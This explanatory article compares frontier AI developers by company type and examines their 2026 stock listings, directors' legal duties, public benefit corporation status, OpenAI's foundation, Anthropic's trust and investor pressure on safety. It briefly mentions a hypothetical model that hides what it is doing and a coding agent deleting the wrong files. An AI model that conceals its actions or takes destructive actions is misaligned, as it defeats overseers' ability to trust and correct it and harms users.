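# Startups and large technology firms in frontier AI: incentives, shareholder obligations and responsibility for safety

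## Which companies build frontier AI, and which of them are startups?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 the best-known examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which write software, answer questions and do office work. The list of frontier developers keeps changing, and a company whose models stop improving drops off it even if they remain useful. Companies of very different ages and sizes build these models, and one view in AI policy is that these differences should decide whom governments consult on AI rules and who controls the data centres.

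The industry calls those data centres and the specialised chips inside them compute. Developers need it both to train a model and to run it for customers. Anthropic's chips, data centres and power cost $8.95 billion in the six months to June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion they cost in the same period of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Some companies can pay bills like that from the profits of an older business, while the rest depend on investors and on selling their models.

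### Three kinds of company

A large technology firm is a diversified company whose profits come mainly from businesses older than its frontier models. Alphabet, the parent of Google, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, make most of their money from advertising. Microsoft sells software and Amazon runs an online store. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres and usually rent capacity to others. The nearest Chinese equivalent is Alibaba, an online-commerce group that has a large cloud business and develops the Qwen models.

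An independent lab is a company founded to build AI models and whose main business is those models, whatever its current value. OpenAI and Anthropic are the largest. Mistral, a Paris company founded in April 2023, had more than 1,000 employees in 2026 and remains private. Z.ai, a Beijing company known abroad as Zhipu AI until 2025, sells the GLM models.

An early-stage startup is a young company that has little revenue and depends on investors' money. Some have raised more than $1 billion. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, and by July it had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which Yann LeCun co-founded in December 2025 after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round.

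DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, is hard to classify. Like an independent lab, it was founded to build AI models, but as of 2025 its money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund its founder also runs. It is grouped here with the independent labs because no other category fits better.

Not all of these companies are strictly at the frontier. The research organisation Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta as probably the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025, though they need not have the best models. It does not place Microsoft and Amazon because its author knew too little about their own model-building. It describes DeepSeek's models as not far behind the leaders in quality. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI and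 Anthropic predominantly rent their compute, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs.

| Company | Kind | Founded | Owner or listing | Main source of revenue | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Large technology firm | 1998 | Alphabet; public since 2004 | Advertising (2025) | Owns most of it and rents part to others (May 2026) |
| Meta | Large technology firm | 2004 | Public since 2012 | Advertising (2025) | Owns most of it; large rental deals since late 2025 |
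| Microsoft | Large technology firm | 1975 | Public since 1986 | Software and cloud services (2025) | Owns data centres and rents capacity to others (October 2026) |
| Amazon | Large technology firm | 1994 | Public since 1997 | Online retail and cloud services (2025) | Owns data centres and rents capacity to others (October 2026) |
| Alibaba | Large technology firm | 1999 | Public in New York since 2014, in Hong Kong since 2019 | Online commerce (2025) | Owns data centres and rents capacity to others (2025) |
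| xAI | Independent lab until 2026, now part of SpaceX | 2023 (SpaceX: 2002) | SpaceX; public since 12 June 2026 | For SpaceX, satellite internet and rocket launches (2025) | Mostly its own; rents one site to Anthropic (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Independent lab | 2021 | Public since 19 November 2026 | Usage fees from businesses (first half of 2026) | Rents most of it (May 2026) |
| OpenAI | Independent lab | 2015 | Private (November 2026) | ChatGPT subscriptions and fees for access to its models (2025) | Rents most of it (May 2026) |
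| Mistral | Independent lab | 2023 | Private (November 2026) | Fees and contracts for its models (2025) | Rents; announced a data centre of its own in June 2025 |
| Z.ai | Independent lab | 2019 | Public in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Sales of its models to organisations (2025) | Rents most of it (2025) |
| DeepSeek | Independent lab, with reservations | 2023 | Private, with High-Flyer's backing (2025) | Fees for access to its models (2025) | High-Flyer's own chips (2025) |

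### The listings of 2026

Until the end of 2025, the word "startup" at least distinguished the independent labs, which had no public shareholders, from the large technology firms, which did. That distinction stopped holding within the next eleven months.

Z.ai was the first to go public, in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by August its market value was $62 billion. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, followed on Nasdaq on 12 June. It had bought Musk's AI company xAI earlier in the year, according to KIOS's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026). SpaceX raised about $75 billion by selling some 555 million shares at $135 each. That price valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, according to *SpaceX shares jump over 11% in Nasdaq debut after record $75B IPO* (Avcioglu, 2026).

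Anthropic went public on 19 November. It and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range the company had first proposed, and raised $81.3 billion. That is a record only if SpaceX's total excludes the extra shares its banks had an option to buy. With those shares, SpaceX's total was $85.7 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Anthropic raised a further $26 billion privately from a group that included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. The shares opened at $111.50, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. By the close the price had fallen to about $97, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic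 raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

The Paypers also calls Anthropic the first frontier AI company to go public. That is true only if one excludes SpaceX, because it also has other businesses, and Z.ai, because its models are less capable than the best ones.

OpenAI is large but still private. It filed a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Fortune* in September that it would not list that year. In October, one of Reuters' sources said OpenAI had told investors its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, a figure the company declined to discuss.

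### What "startup" now means

The press still calls OpenAI and Anthropic startups. In September 2026, The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026* (2026) described OpenAI as "one of the world's most valuable startups". A month later, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) called Anthropic "the startup behind the Claude family of AI models" while the company was preparing one of the largest share sales in history.

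By any ordinary test, Anthropic had stopped being a startup well before it listed. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 and had about 5,300 employees by the autumn. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 80% of it usage fees from businesses, as Kahn (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. American securities law allows young companies coming to market to disclose less than others if they qualify as an "emerging growth company", which requires annual revenue below $1.235 billion. Anthropic did not tick the box for that category on the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus of 26 October.

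xAI has moved further, from one kind of company towards another. Musk founded it in 2023 as an independent lab. It now sits inside a company dating from 2002 with rockets and a satellite internet service, which is roughly the position DeepMind has held inside Google since 2014. Roughly, because the definition of a large technology firm turns on profits from older businesses, and SpaceX has no profits overall. It lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and another $4.28 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on Avcioglu's figures. SpaceX has the structure of a large technology firm without the cushion.

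Ownership also makes it harder to separate startups from large technology firms. By October 2026 Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both had promised more. According to Hindustan Times, these two companies and Microsoft also rent computing power to Anthropic, sell Claude to their own cloud customers and offer competing models. Anthropic earned 11% of its revenue through the three companies' cloud marketplaces in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. A rule that helped independent labs at the expense of large technology firms would therefore return some of the benefit to those firms as shareholders and resellers.

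### The argument and its two versions

The argument for treating startups and large technology firms differently is that they have different priorities and owe different things to their shareholders, and so behave differently on safety. On this view, governments should take the kind of company into account when they decide whom to consult about AI rules and who may control compute.

In TPR's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026), Songyee Yoon, who runs an AI venture fund, gave a common reason for believing the opening step. She said that early investors such as venture funds buy into the promise of a technology, whereas stock market investors care more about profits and a workable business. This is plausible, but the contrast is between kinds of investor. Anthropic moved from early investors to the stock market on a Thursday in November with the same products,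 staff and chief executive as the day before.

Companies with different priorities and different duties to their shareholders do not necessarily behave differently on safety. They may test their models equally carefully because their customers insist on it or because their managers fear the same accident. Only evidence of what they have done can settle whether their behaviour differs. The conclusion about consultation and compute also requires a value judgement. If one kind of company behaved worse, a government might reasonably consult it less, to limit its influence on the rules, or more, because it is the kind the rules most need to bind.

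People also disagree about which kind of company is worse. Many suspect the startups first. A lab with a single line of business has no advertising profits to fall back on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2026 that if you buy computing capacity for growth that arrives a year late, "then you go bankrupt". A company in that position has a strong motive to release its next model on time. The founders of such companies may also answer to nobody. Gill Whitehead of the Oxford Internet Institute argues in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, an essay from before the SpaceX listing, that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced the usual checks on executives with their own arrangements, and that the public now depends on "the precarious scaffolding of a few founders' good intentions". A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026,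 and who had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

Neither of them claims that Google or Microsoft does better, though. Whitehead traces founder control back to Alphabet and Meta, whose founders hold most of the votes but a minority of the shares. Her essay supports the charge against the labs, but not the comparison with big technology firms that the argument depends on.

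The opposite view is that the danger lies in the large listed company, which has to satisfy shareholders every quarter and so cannot hold back a profitable product. Altman comes close to this view. In an interview reported by Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, he said that OpenAI must be able to take decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", and that with so much happening in AI safety this was "an ill-advised moment to go public". OpenAI had already written, when it announced its confidential filing on 8 June, that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Financial Express, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*, 2026).

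Altman is not a neutral source, and safety was not the only reason for waiting. Ma notes that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, mainly because it was worried that SpaceX's shares had fallen after their initial jump. In August, a month before the *Fortune* interview, OpenAI's chief financial officer told staff that the company would be public in 2027, or sooner if business kept improving, and that the $122 billion it had raised in March allowed it to choose when to list.

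Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, said in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if Anthropic takes safety decisions that hurt its earnings, "the stock price will react". The blogger thezvi thought this pressure was affecting Anthropic before trading began. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he read the prospectus as an attempt to "sound as much as possible like a normal company" and play down what Anthropic would give up for safety. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that "we will not bend to either business nor political pressure", but nobody can yet check whether Anthropic will keep that promise.

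Whitehead and Altman disagree about who is dangerous and also group the companies differently, though neither divides them into startups and large firms. Whitehead separates companies that a few insiders control from those with ordinary board oversight. This puts Meta and SpaceX in the first group and Microsoft, where each share carries one vote, in the second. Altman separates private companies from listed ones. Anthropic has been in the listed group with Microsoft and Meta since 19 November 2026, while OpenAI and Mistral are private.

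## What do AI companies legally owe their shareholders?

In the United States, directors' duties come from the law of the state where a company is incorporated, and in most respects they are the same for a ten-person startup and a company on Nasdaq. Company law does not give private companies more freedom than listed ones to act against their shareholders' financial interests, although Altman's case for staying private rests on the assumption that they have it. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon were Delaware corporations in 2025, as are OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft is a Washington State corporation and SpaceX a Texas one. The companies differ more in their charters, some of which add a public purpose to the pursuit of profit, and in who holds the votes.

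### Directors' duties in an ordinary company

Directors of a Delaware company owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. Directors breach the duty of care only through gross negligence, and Delaware lets a company waive damages for such breaches in its charter, as most large companies do. A charter cannot waive damages for breaches of the duty of loyalty.

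Courts also follow the business judgment rule, under which they do not second-guess business decisions made with care and without conflicts of interest. A shareholder who merely thinks a decision was foolish has no case. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a minority shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball club sued over its refusal to install lights for night games, claiming that this lost the club money. Philip Wrigley, who controlled the club, had refused partly because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the suit because the shareholder had alleged no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest, and added that a decent neighbourhood might be good for the club in the long run.

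### Must directors maximise profit?

Some case law supports the belief that companies must maximise value for their shareholders. The clearest Delaware ruling is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had three shareholders: its founder Craig Newmark, its chief executive Jim Buckmaster, and eBay, which owned about 28%. Newmark and Buckmaster ran the site largely as a community service and charged for very few advertisements. After eBay launched a competing site, they adopted a "poison pill", which made it ruinous for eBay to buy more shares and hard for it to sell its own as a block. They said this protected Craigslist's culture. Chancellor William Chandler struck it down, holding that directors of a for-profit Delaware corporation cannot openly adopt a policy of not maximising its economic value for the stockholders.

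However, Chandler did not order Craigslist to charge more, and Newmark and Buckmaster remained free to run it as cheaply as before. They lost because they had used a defensive measure against a fellow shareholder and justified it without reference to shareholders' benefit. Craigslist was a private company with a few dozen employees, so the leading case for profit maximisation counts against the view that the duty begins with a stock market listing.

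Delaware courts require a board to seek the highest price only when it is selling control of the company for cash, under *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986). Otherwise the board chooses its own time horizon. In *Paramount v. Time* (1989), the Delaware Supreme Court let Time's directors go ahead with their plan to buy Warner even though Paramount was offering Time's shareholders a large immediate gain.

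More recently, Meta shareholder James McRitchie sued the company's directors for ignoring losses in its investors' other holdings. He argued that most of Meta's investors own shares across the whole market and so lose money when Meta profits at the expense of other companies. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the suit in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that one company and should pursue its long-term value. The board of an ordinary corporation may therefore disregard the harm its AI models do to others, even when that harm reduces the value of its shareholders' other investments.

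Directors of an ordinary company must aim at shareholders' long-term benefit, but they may treat safety as a means to it, and courts will not check their calculations. An AI company can easily justify safety this way, since a serious accident would bring lawsuits and drive away customers. The law protects the board unless it admits that a decision will cost shareholders money in both the short and long term and makes it anyway. Many directors seem to believe they have less discretion than this. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) reports the view of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that boards' mistaken ideas about their duties are one reason companies abandon social commitments.

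### The duty to watch for serious risks

Directors can also breach their duties by failing to oversee the company. This rule began with *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid some $250 million after its staff were accused of paying doctors for referrals. Chancellor William Allen wrote that a board must make sure that information about such problems can reach it. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), holding that directors are liable if they never tried to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. The court classed both failures as disloyalty, so a charter waiver does not protect directors from liability for them.

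Shareholder suits accusing directors of failing to oversee a company's risks nearly always failed until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. The company made almost nothing but ice cream, yet its board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject. The court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to the business. Two years later, another Delaware court allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

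By this reasoning, the duty should weigh more heavily on an independent lab than on a large technology firm. Model safety is as central to Anthropic as food safety was to Blue Bell, whereas Alphabet's board could argue that it has many businesses to watch. No court has yet applied the test to a frontier model, and a claim might be hard to win without a broken law, which successful claims usually involve. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses, the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a bad business risk. Food and aircraft makers have long been subject to detailed safety rules, but AI developers had almost none until recently. A California statute in force since January 2026 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so future plaintiffs could cite a violation of that statute.

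Shareholder suits over alleged failures of oversight in other fields have already led to settlements at large technology firms. In 2025 Alphabet settled a suit over its antitrust record by promising to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years, and Meta's current and former directors settled one over users' privacy for $190 million.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company and a stated public benefit. The company writes that benefit into its charter and can make it very broad. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, referred to AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions referred to AI for humanity's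 long-term benefit. Almost any decision about a model could fit either wording.

PBC status mainly removes the legal problem that Newmark and Buckmaster ran into. A PBC's directors may say openly that they are giving up profit for the public benefit, and they may sell the company to a lower bidder who will look after it better. But Delaware applies the business judgment rule to how directors balance these interests. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors with no conflict of interest do not act in bad faith or breach their duty of loyalty merely by balancing badly.

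Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. They must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less and the company is listed. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November. At that price, $2 million is about 22,500 shares, which any mid-sized fund could hold. OpenAI is unlisted, so the full 2% applies, and few investors hold that much. The people a model might harm cannot sue either company under the PBC statute, though they can still claim damages for injury.

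This is why scholars doubt that the form achieves much. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes two criticisms. The first is that the form protects outsiders weakly, because only shareholders can sue to enforce it. They have little reason to complain that the company earned too much, and courts defer to the board anyway. The second is that the form is redundant, because the business judgment rule already lets an ordinary board take outsiders into account. Both criticisms are largely right, but the form still matters to a board that wants to give up profit and say so. It also makes it harder for a board to tell its staff that the law forbids giving up profit.

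A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Musk set up xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, and it had dropped that status by May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. In Delaware, dropping the status takes a simple majority of shareholders' votes unless the company's charter requires more.

### Founders with most of the votes

Shareholders' main power over directors is to replace them, but outside investors at most of these companies cannot do so. Alphabet's shares carry one vote, ten votes or none, depending on their class. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the ten-vote shares and so have a little over half of all votes. Meta also has a ten-vote class, which gave Mark Zuckerberg about 61% of the votes in 2025 on about 13% of the shares. He can therefore elect and remove every director by himself, and outside shareholders'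 proposals at the annual meeting pass only if he agrees. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) notes that Meta resisted activist shareholders' proposals on children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is controlled by its founder and incorporated in Texas, where the law favours directors more than it does in Delaware. Musk moved the company's legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge cancelled his Tesla pay package, and he kept voting control when SpaceX listed. A 2025 Texas law wrote the business judgment rule into statute for listed companies. To overcome it, a shareholder must prove something like fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing breach of law. The same law lets a company require shareholders to hold a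 minimum stake, of up to 3% of its stock, before they can sue on its behalf. At SpaceX's listing price, 3% was worth about $53 billion.

Dual-class shares are no longer limited to a few giants. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, according to figures cited by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Among the companies discussed here, only Microsoft and Amazon have one vote per share. Founder control is therefore found in both startups and large technology firms. Whether it helps safety depends on the founder, because the extra votes protect a chief executive from impatient investors whether that executive is cautious or reckless.

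### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI began as a charity. A charity has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its purpose. OpenAI later raised money through for-profit subsidiaries, and in October 2025 it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation (PBC) controlled by the original charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns only 26% of the PBC but can appoint and remove all of its directors. A memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms this power (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

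Under the memorandum, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general, who also had to approve the restructuring, obtained a further condition that the PBC's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Directors of an ordinary PBC must balance shareholders' interests with other interests even on these questions, so OpenAI's directors owe their shareholders less on safety and security than Anthropic's do.

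How independently these powers are used depends on who holds them. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and the tax-law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board without a vote. OpenAI's chief executive ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to overrule him if it disagrees. The old board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within days.

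The conditions may not last either. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure lowered OpenAI's valuation in a stock market listing, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

### Musk v. OpenAI

The attorneys general matter so much here because normally only the state and a charity's own directors can sue to enforce its purpose. Musk, who had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years, sued as a donor in 2024. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI had betrayed the charity's mission by commercialising its technology with Microsoft, and he wanted the restructuring undone.

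Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed them. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict left OpenAI's structure in place, but because it rested on the time limit, it did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. In practice, the dismissal left the two states as the only outsiders able to hold the Foundation to its purpose.

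### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic divides power between two groups, each of which holds a single special share with no claim on profits. The first group, its seven co-founders, owns the only Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Its weight adjusts at each vote so that new stock does not dilute it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic* (2026), which describes the final prospectus. The public holds Class A shares, which carry one vote each and together make up the remaining 49.9%. Class N shares, which business partners such as Amazon and Google hold, generally carry no vote.

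The founders' control does not depend on their wealth. The prospectus lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for them in total, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), or roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and would still keep their 50.1% of the vote. Each of the seven founders, including Dario Amodei, has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can normally decide how the 50.1% is cast, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). If they cannot form a majority, the 50.1% is generally divided in the same proportions as the public's votes.

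The second group is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees whose Class T share lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders' votes decide the other three. The October prospectus denied the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026) notes that they cannot dismiss the chief executive and can only replace directors who refuse to do so. The prospectus also does not make clear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, could recall no explicit requirement that the board decide.

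The trust's right to choose a majority of the board also helps only if it fills its seats. On 7 October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. Later that month, the trust had four trustees instead of the intended five. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, so its trustees may not have been chosen to oversee AI safety.

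It is unclear who would sue the trustees if they were lax. The trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, and its agreement is not public. Anthropic's lawyers have said the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that shareholders might sue trustees who hurt the company, but presumably not trustees who let it do something unsafe and profitable.

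Accounts of how the trust can be ended have changed with Anthropic's documents. Long before the listing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. The same site's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found voting thresholds in an older charter, including one of 85% of the voting power, excluding the trust's share, but did not establish whether these were the provisions Anthropic had described. In June 2026, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. By October, loops found no such override in the amended charter, which required the trust's consent to convert its share into ordinary stock, so any override had to be in the private trust agreement.

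The listing then took the decisive votes away from outside investors. In thezvi's reading of the October prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees vote through a separate class of stock, Class E, on a few special matters, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The final prospectus sets separate conditions for amending the trust's share and preserves the trust's right to appoint directors after the founders' share is gone. The founders' share begins to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days, and Anthropic cancels it after a further 450 days. Critics used to warn that investors would revolt against the trust, but the main danger to it now comes from the founders, at least until most of them have left.

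The table sets the formal powers side by side.

| Company | Who elects and removes directors | Who can sue over directors' duties | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (2025) | Page and Brin, with just over half the votes | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Management and the board |
| Meta (2025) | Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Management and the board |
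| Microsoft (2025) | Shareholders, one vote per share | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Management and the board |
| SpaceX, including xAI (June 2026) | Musk | Shareholders; Texas law allows a minimum holding of up to 3% | Management and the board |
| OpenAI (November 2026) | The Foundation, for every seat | Shareholders with 2%, over the PBC's balance; the state, over the Foundation's purpose | The chief executive, the board and the Foundation's safety committee |
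| Anthropic (November 2026) | The trust for four seats, the founders' votes for three | Shareholders with $2 million of stock, over the PBC's balance | Management and the board; the trust only by changing directors |

### If a board delays a model by three months

Suppose a company has finished a model that would earn several billion dollars in its first quarter on sale. The safety team reports that the model sometimes hides what it is doing, and the board infuriates a shareholder by postponing the release for three months.

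A shareholder who objected to a delayed model release at Alphabet or Meta could sue the directors on the company's behalf. He would almost certainly lose, because the directors had read a report, had nothing to gain personally, and could say that a scandal would have cost more than the delay. He could also vote against them at the next annual meeting, but the founders would outvote him. At Microsoft his vote would count in proportion to his shares, and with enough allies he could replace the board, though the model would probably be on sale before the meeting. At SpaceX he might not own enough stock to sue, and if he did, he would have to prove something close to deliberate wrongdoing.

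OpenAI's shareholders are in the weakest position. They need 2% of the shares to sue over how the directors balance competing interests, and even then, the directors must ignore lost profit when deciding safety questions. Only the Foundation can replace the directors. Because the company is private, dissatisfied investors also cannot sell their shares on an exchange.

A shareholder needs only $2 million of Anthropic stock to bring a claim that the board balanced the interests wrongly, but the business judgment rule would then favor the board. He also could not argue that he wasn't warned, because the prospectus said that Anthropic might delay or abandon opportunities in pursuit of the public benefit. He cannot remove any director against the wishes of the founders and the trust, though he can sell his shares immediately.

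A shareholder would have a better case against a listed company for lying about a model's delay than for the delay itself. Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about matters important to the share price. If the chief executive announced that the model was ready and on schedule while knowing of the delay, investors who bought shares relying on that statement could claim their losses.

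If the board instead read the report and released the model on time, and someone was badly hurt, shareholders of any of the Delaware companies could bring a *Caremark* claim. The claim would be strongest if the board had ignored repeated warnings and the company had broken a safety law. But shareholders could bring it only after the harm, and any damages would go to the company rather than to the victims. OpenAI's safety committee could have stopped the release beforehand, and the Foundation could have replaced the directors. Anthropic's trust could have removed its four directors and appointed others who would vote to wait. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, only the founders who hold the votes have comparable power over the board, and they also sit on it.

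## How do investors, employees and stock markets press on safety decisions?

A board that holds back a dangerous model for three months faces little risk from the courts, but it may face more from investors who refuse to put in more money, engineers who leave for a competitor and shareholders who sell. These people can press for a release without any legal right to do so, because the company depends on them.

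### Startups and their investors

An early-stage startup usually spends investors' money for years before it earns much. Venture funds usually invest in rounds, and their influence over the managers grows as the cash runs down, as the legal scholar Gad Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. The founders can look for money elsewhere, but if the investors who know the company best decline to invest again, other investors will wonder why. A fund can therefore make its next investment conditional on the startup releasing a product early, even if the fund has no seat on the board.

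Venture funds also depend on a few very large winners, because most of the companies they back fail. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies and nine fail. The tenth must return more than $100 million before the fund makes any profit, so a company that merely doubles in value is of little use. Such an investor may prefer a hurried release that could make the company dominant or ruin it, because the fund can lose only the $10 million it has already invested. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that venture funds have a reason to encourage risky strategies, and economists have also modelled this gamble formally.

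OpenAI tried to limit this appetite by capping investors' returns at up to 100 times what they had put in. Weiss thinks such caps can backfire, because an investor close to the cap gains little if the company is worth far more in ten years, and so has less reason to give up profit now for safety measures that would raise its value later. Caps also hardly affect Microsoft or Google, which invest in labs partly to sell cloud capacity and get early access to new technology. OpenAI dropped its caps when it restructured in October 2025.

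The largest labs are no longer short of cash. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held most of it, so no single investor could have forced it to release a model by withholding money. But its long-term contracts put it under a different financial pressure. Since late 2025, it has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It owes this money however much customers use Claude, while most of its revenue depends on that use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes the company's warning that slower growth could leave it short of cash and in default on its financing.

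These contracts make delay expensive. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before the prospectus came from models less than six months old. If the company released no new models for half a year while its competitors continued to, it could lose many of those sales and would still have to pay for the chips.

Customers can also push a lab towards safety. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told *Fortune* in late 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also needed to avoid disaster. He is probably right about faults that hurt the buyer, such as a coding agent that deletes the wrong files. But a bank that uses Claude to check contracts has much less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon.

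### Large firms and their older businesses

Google and Meta can delay a model release for longer than Anthropic can. If Google postponed a Gemini model by three months, advertising revenue would still pay for its staff and data centres, whereas Anthropic told investors that it earns "substantially all of our revenue" from AI.

An established firm also has an existing business to protect, which can be a reason to delay a release or, once a competitor threatens that business, to hurry. In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told employees that Google was moving more cautiously than a small startup because wrong answers could do more damage to its reputation. Two months later, with ChatGPT apparently threatening its search engine, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion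 in market value in a day after an advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope.

Investors punish large companies for seeming slow as well as for visible mistakes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites Samsung, which lost more than $120 billion in value because investors feared it was losing the AI race. Samsung mainly sells chips and electronics, so it lost value because of missed sales, not because it held back a model for safety. Still, a chief executive considering a safety delay cannot be sure that shareholders will distinguish it from falling behind.

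Listed American companies also report their results every quarter, and their managers try not to fall short of analysts' forecasts. They can avoid a shortfall by cutting spending that brings no immediate return, such as safety testing. The accounting scholars Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in 2017 that workers got hurt more often at firms that just met or narrowly beat their forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The firms in the first group had also cut discretionary spending and given employees more work. This finding is a correlation and concerns workplace injuries rather than software, but it suggests that trying to meet a quarterly target can reduce safety even when nobody decides to sacrifice it.

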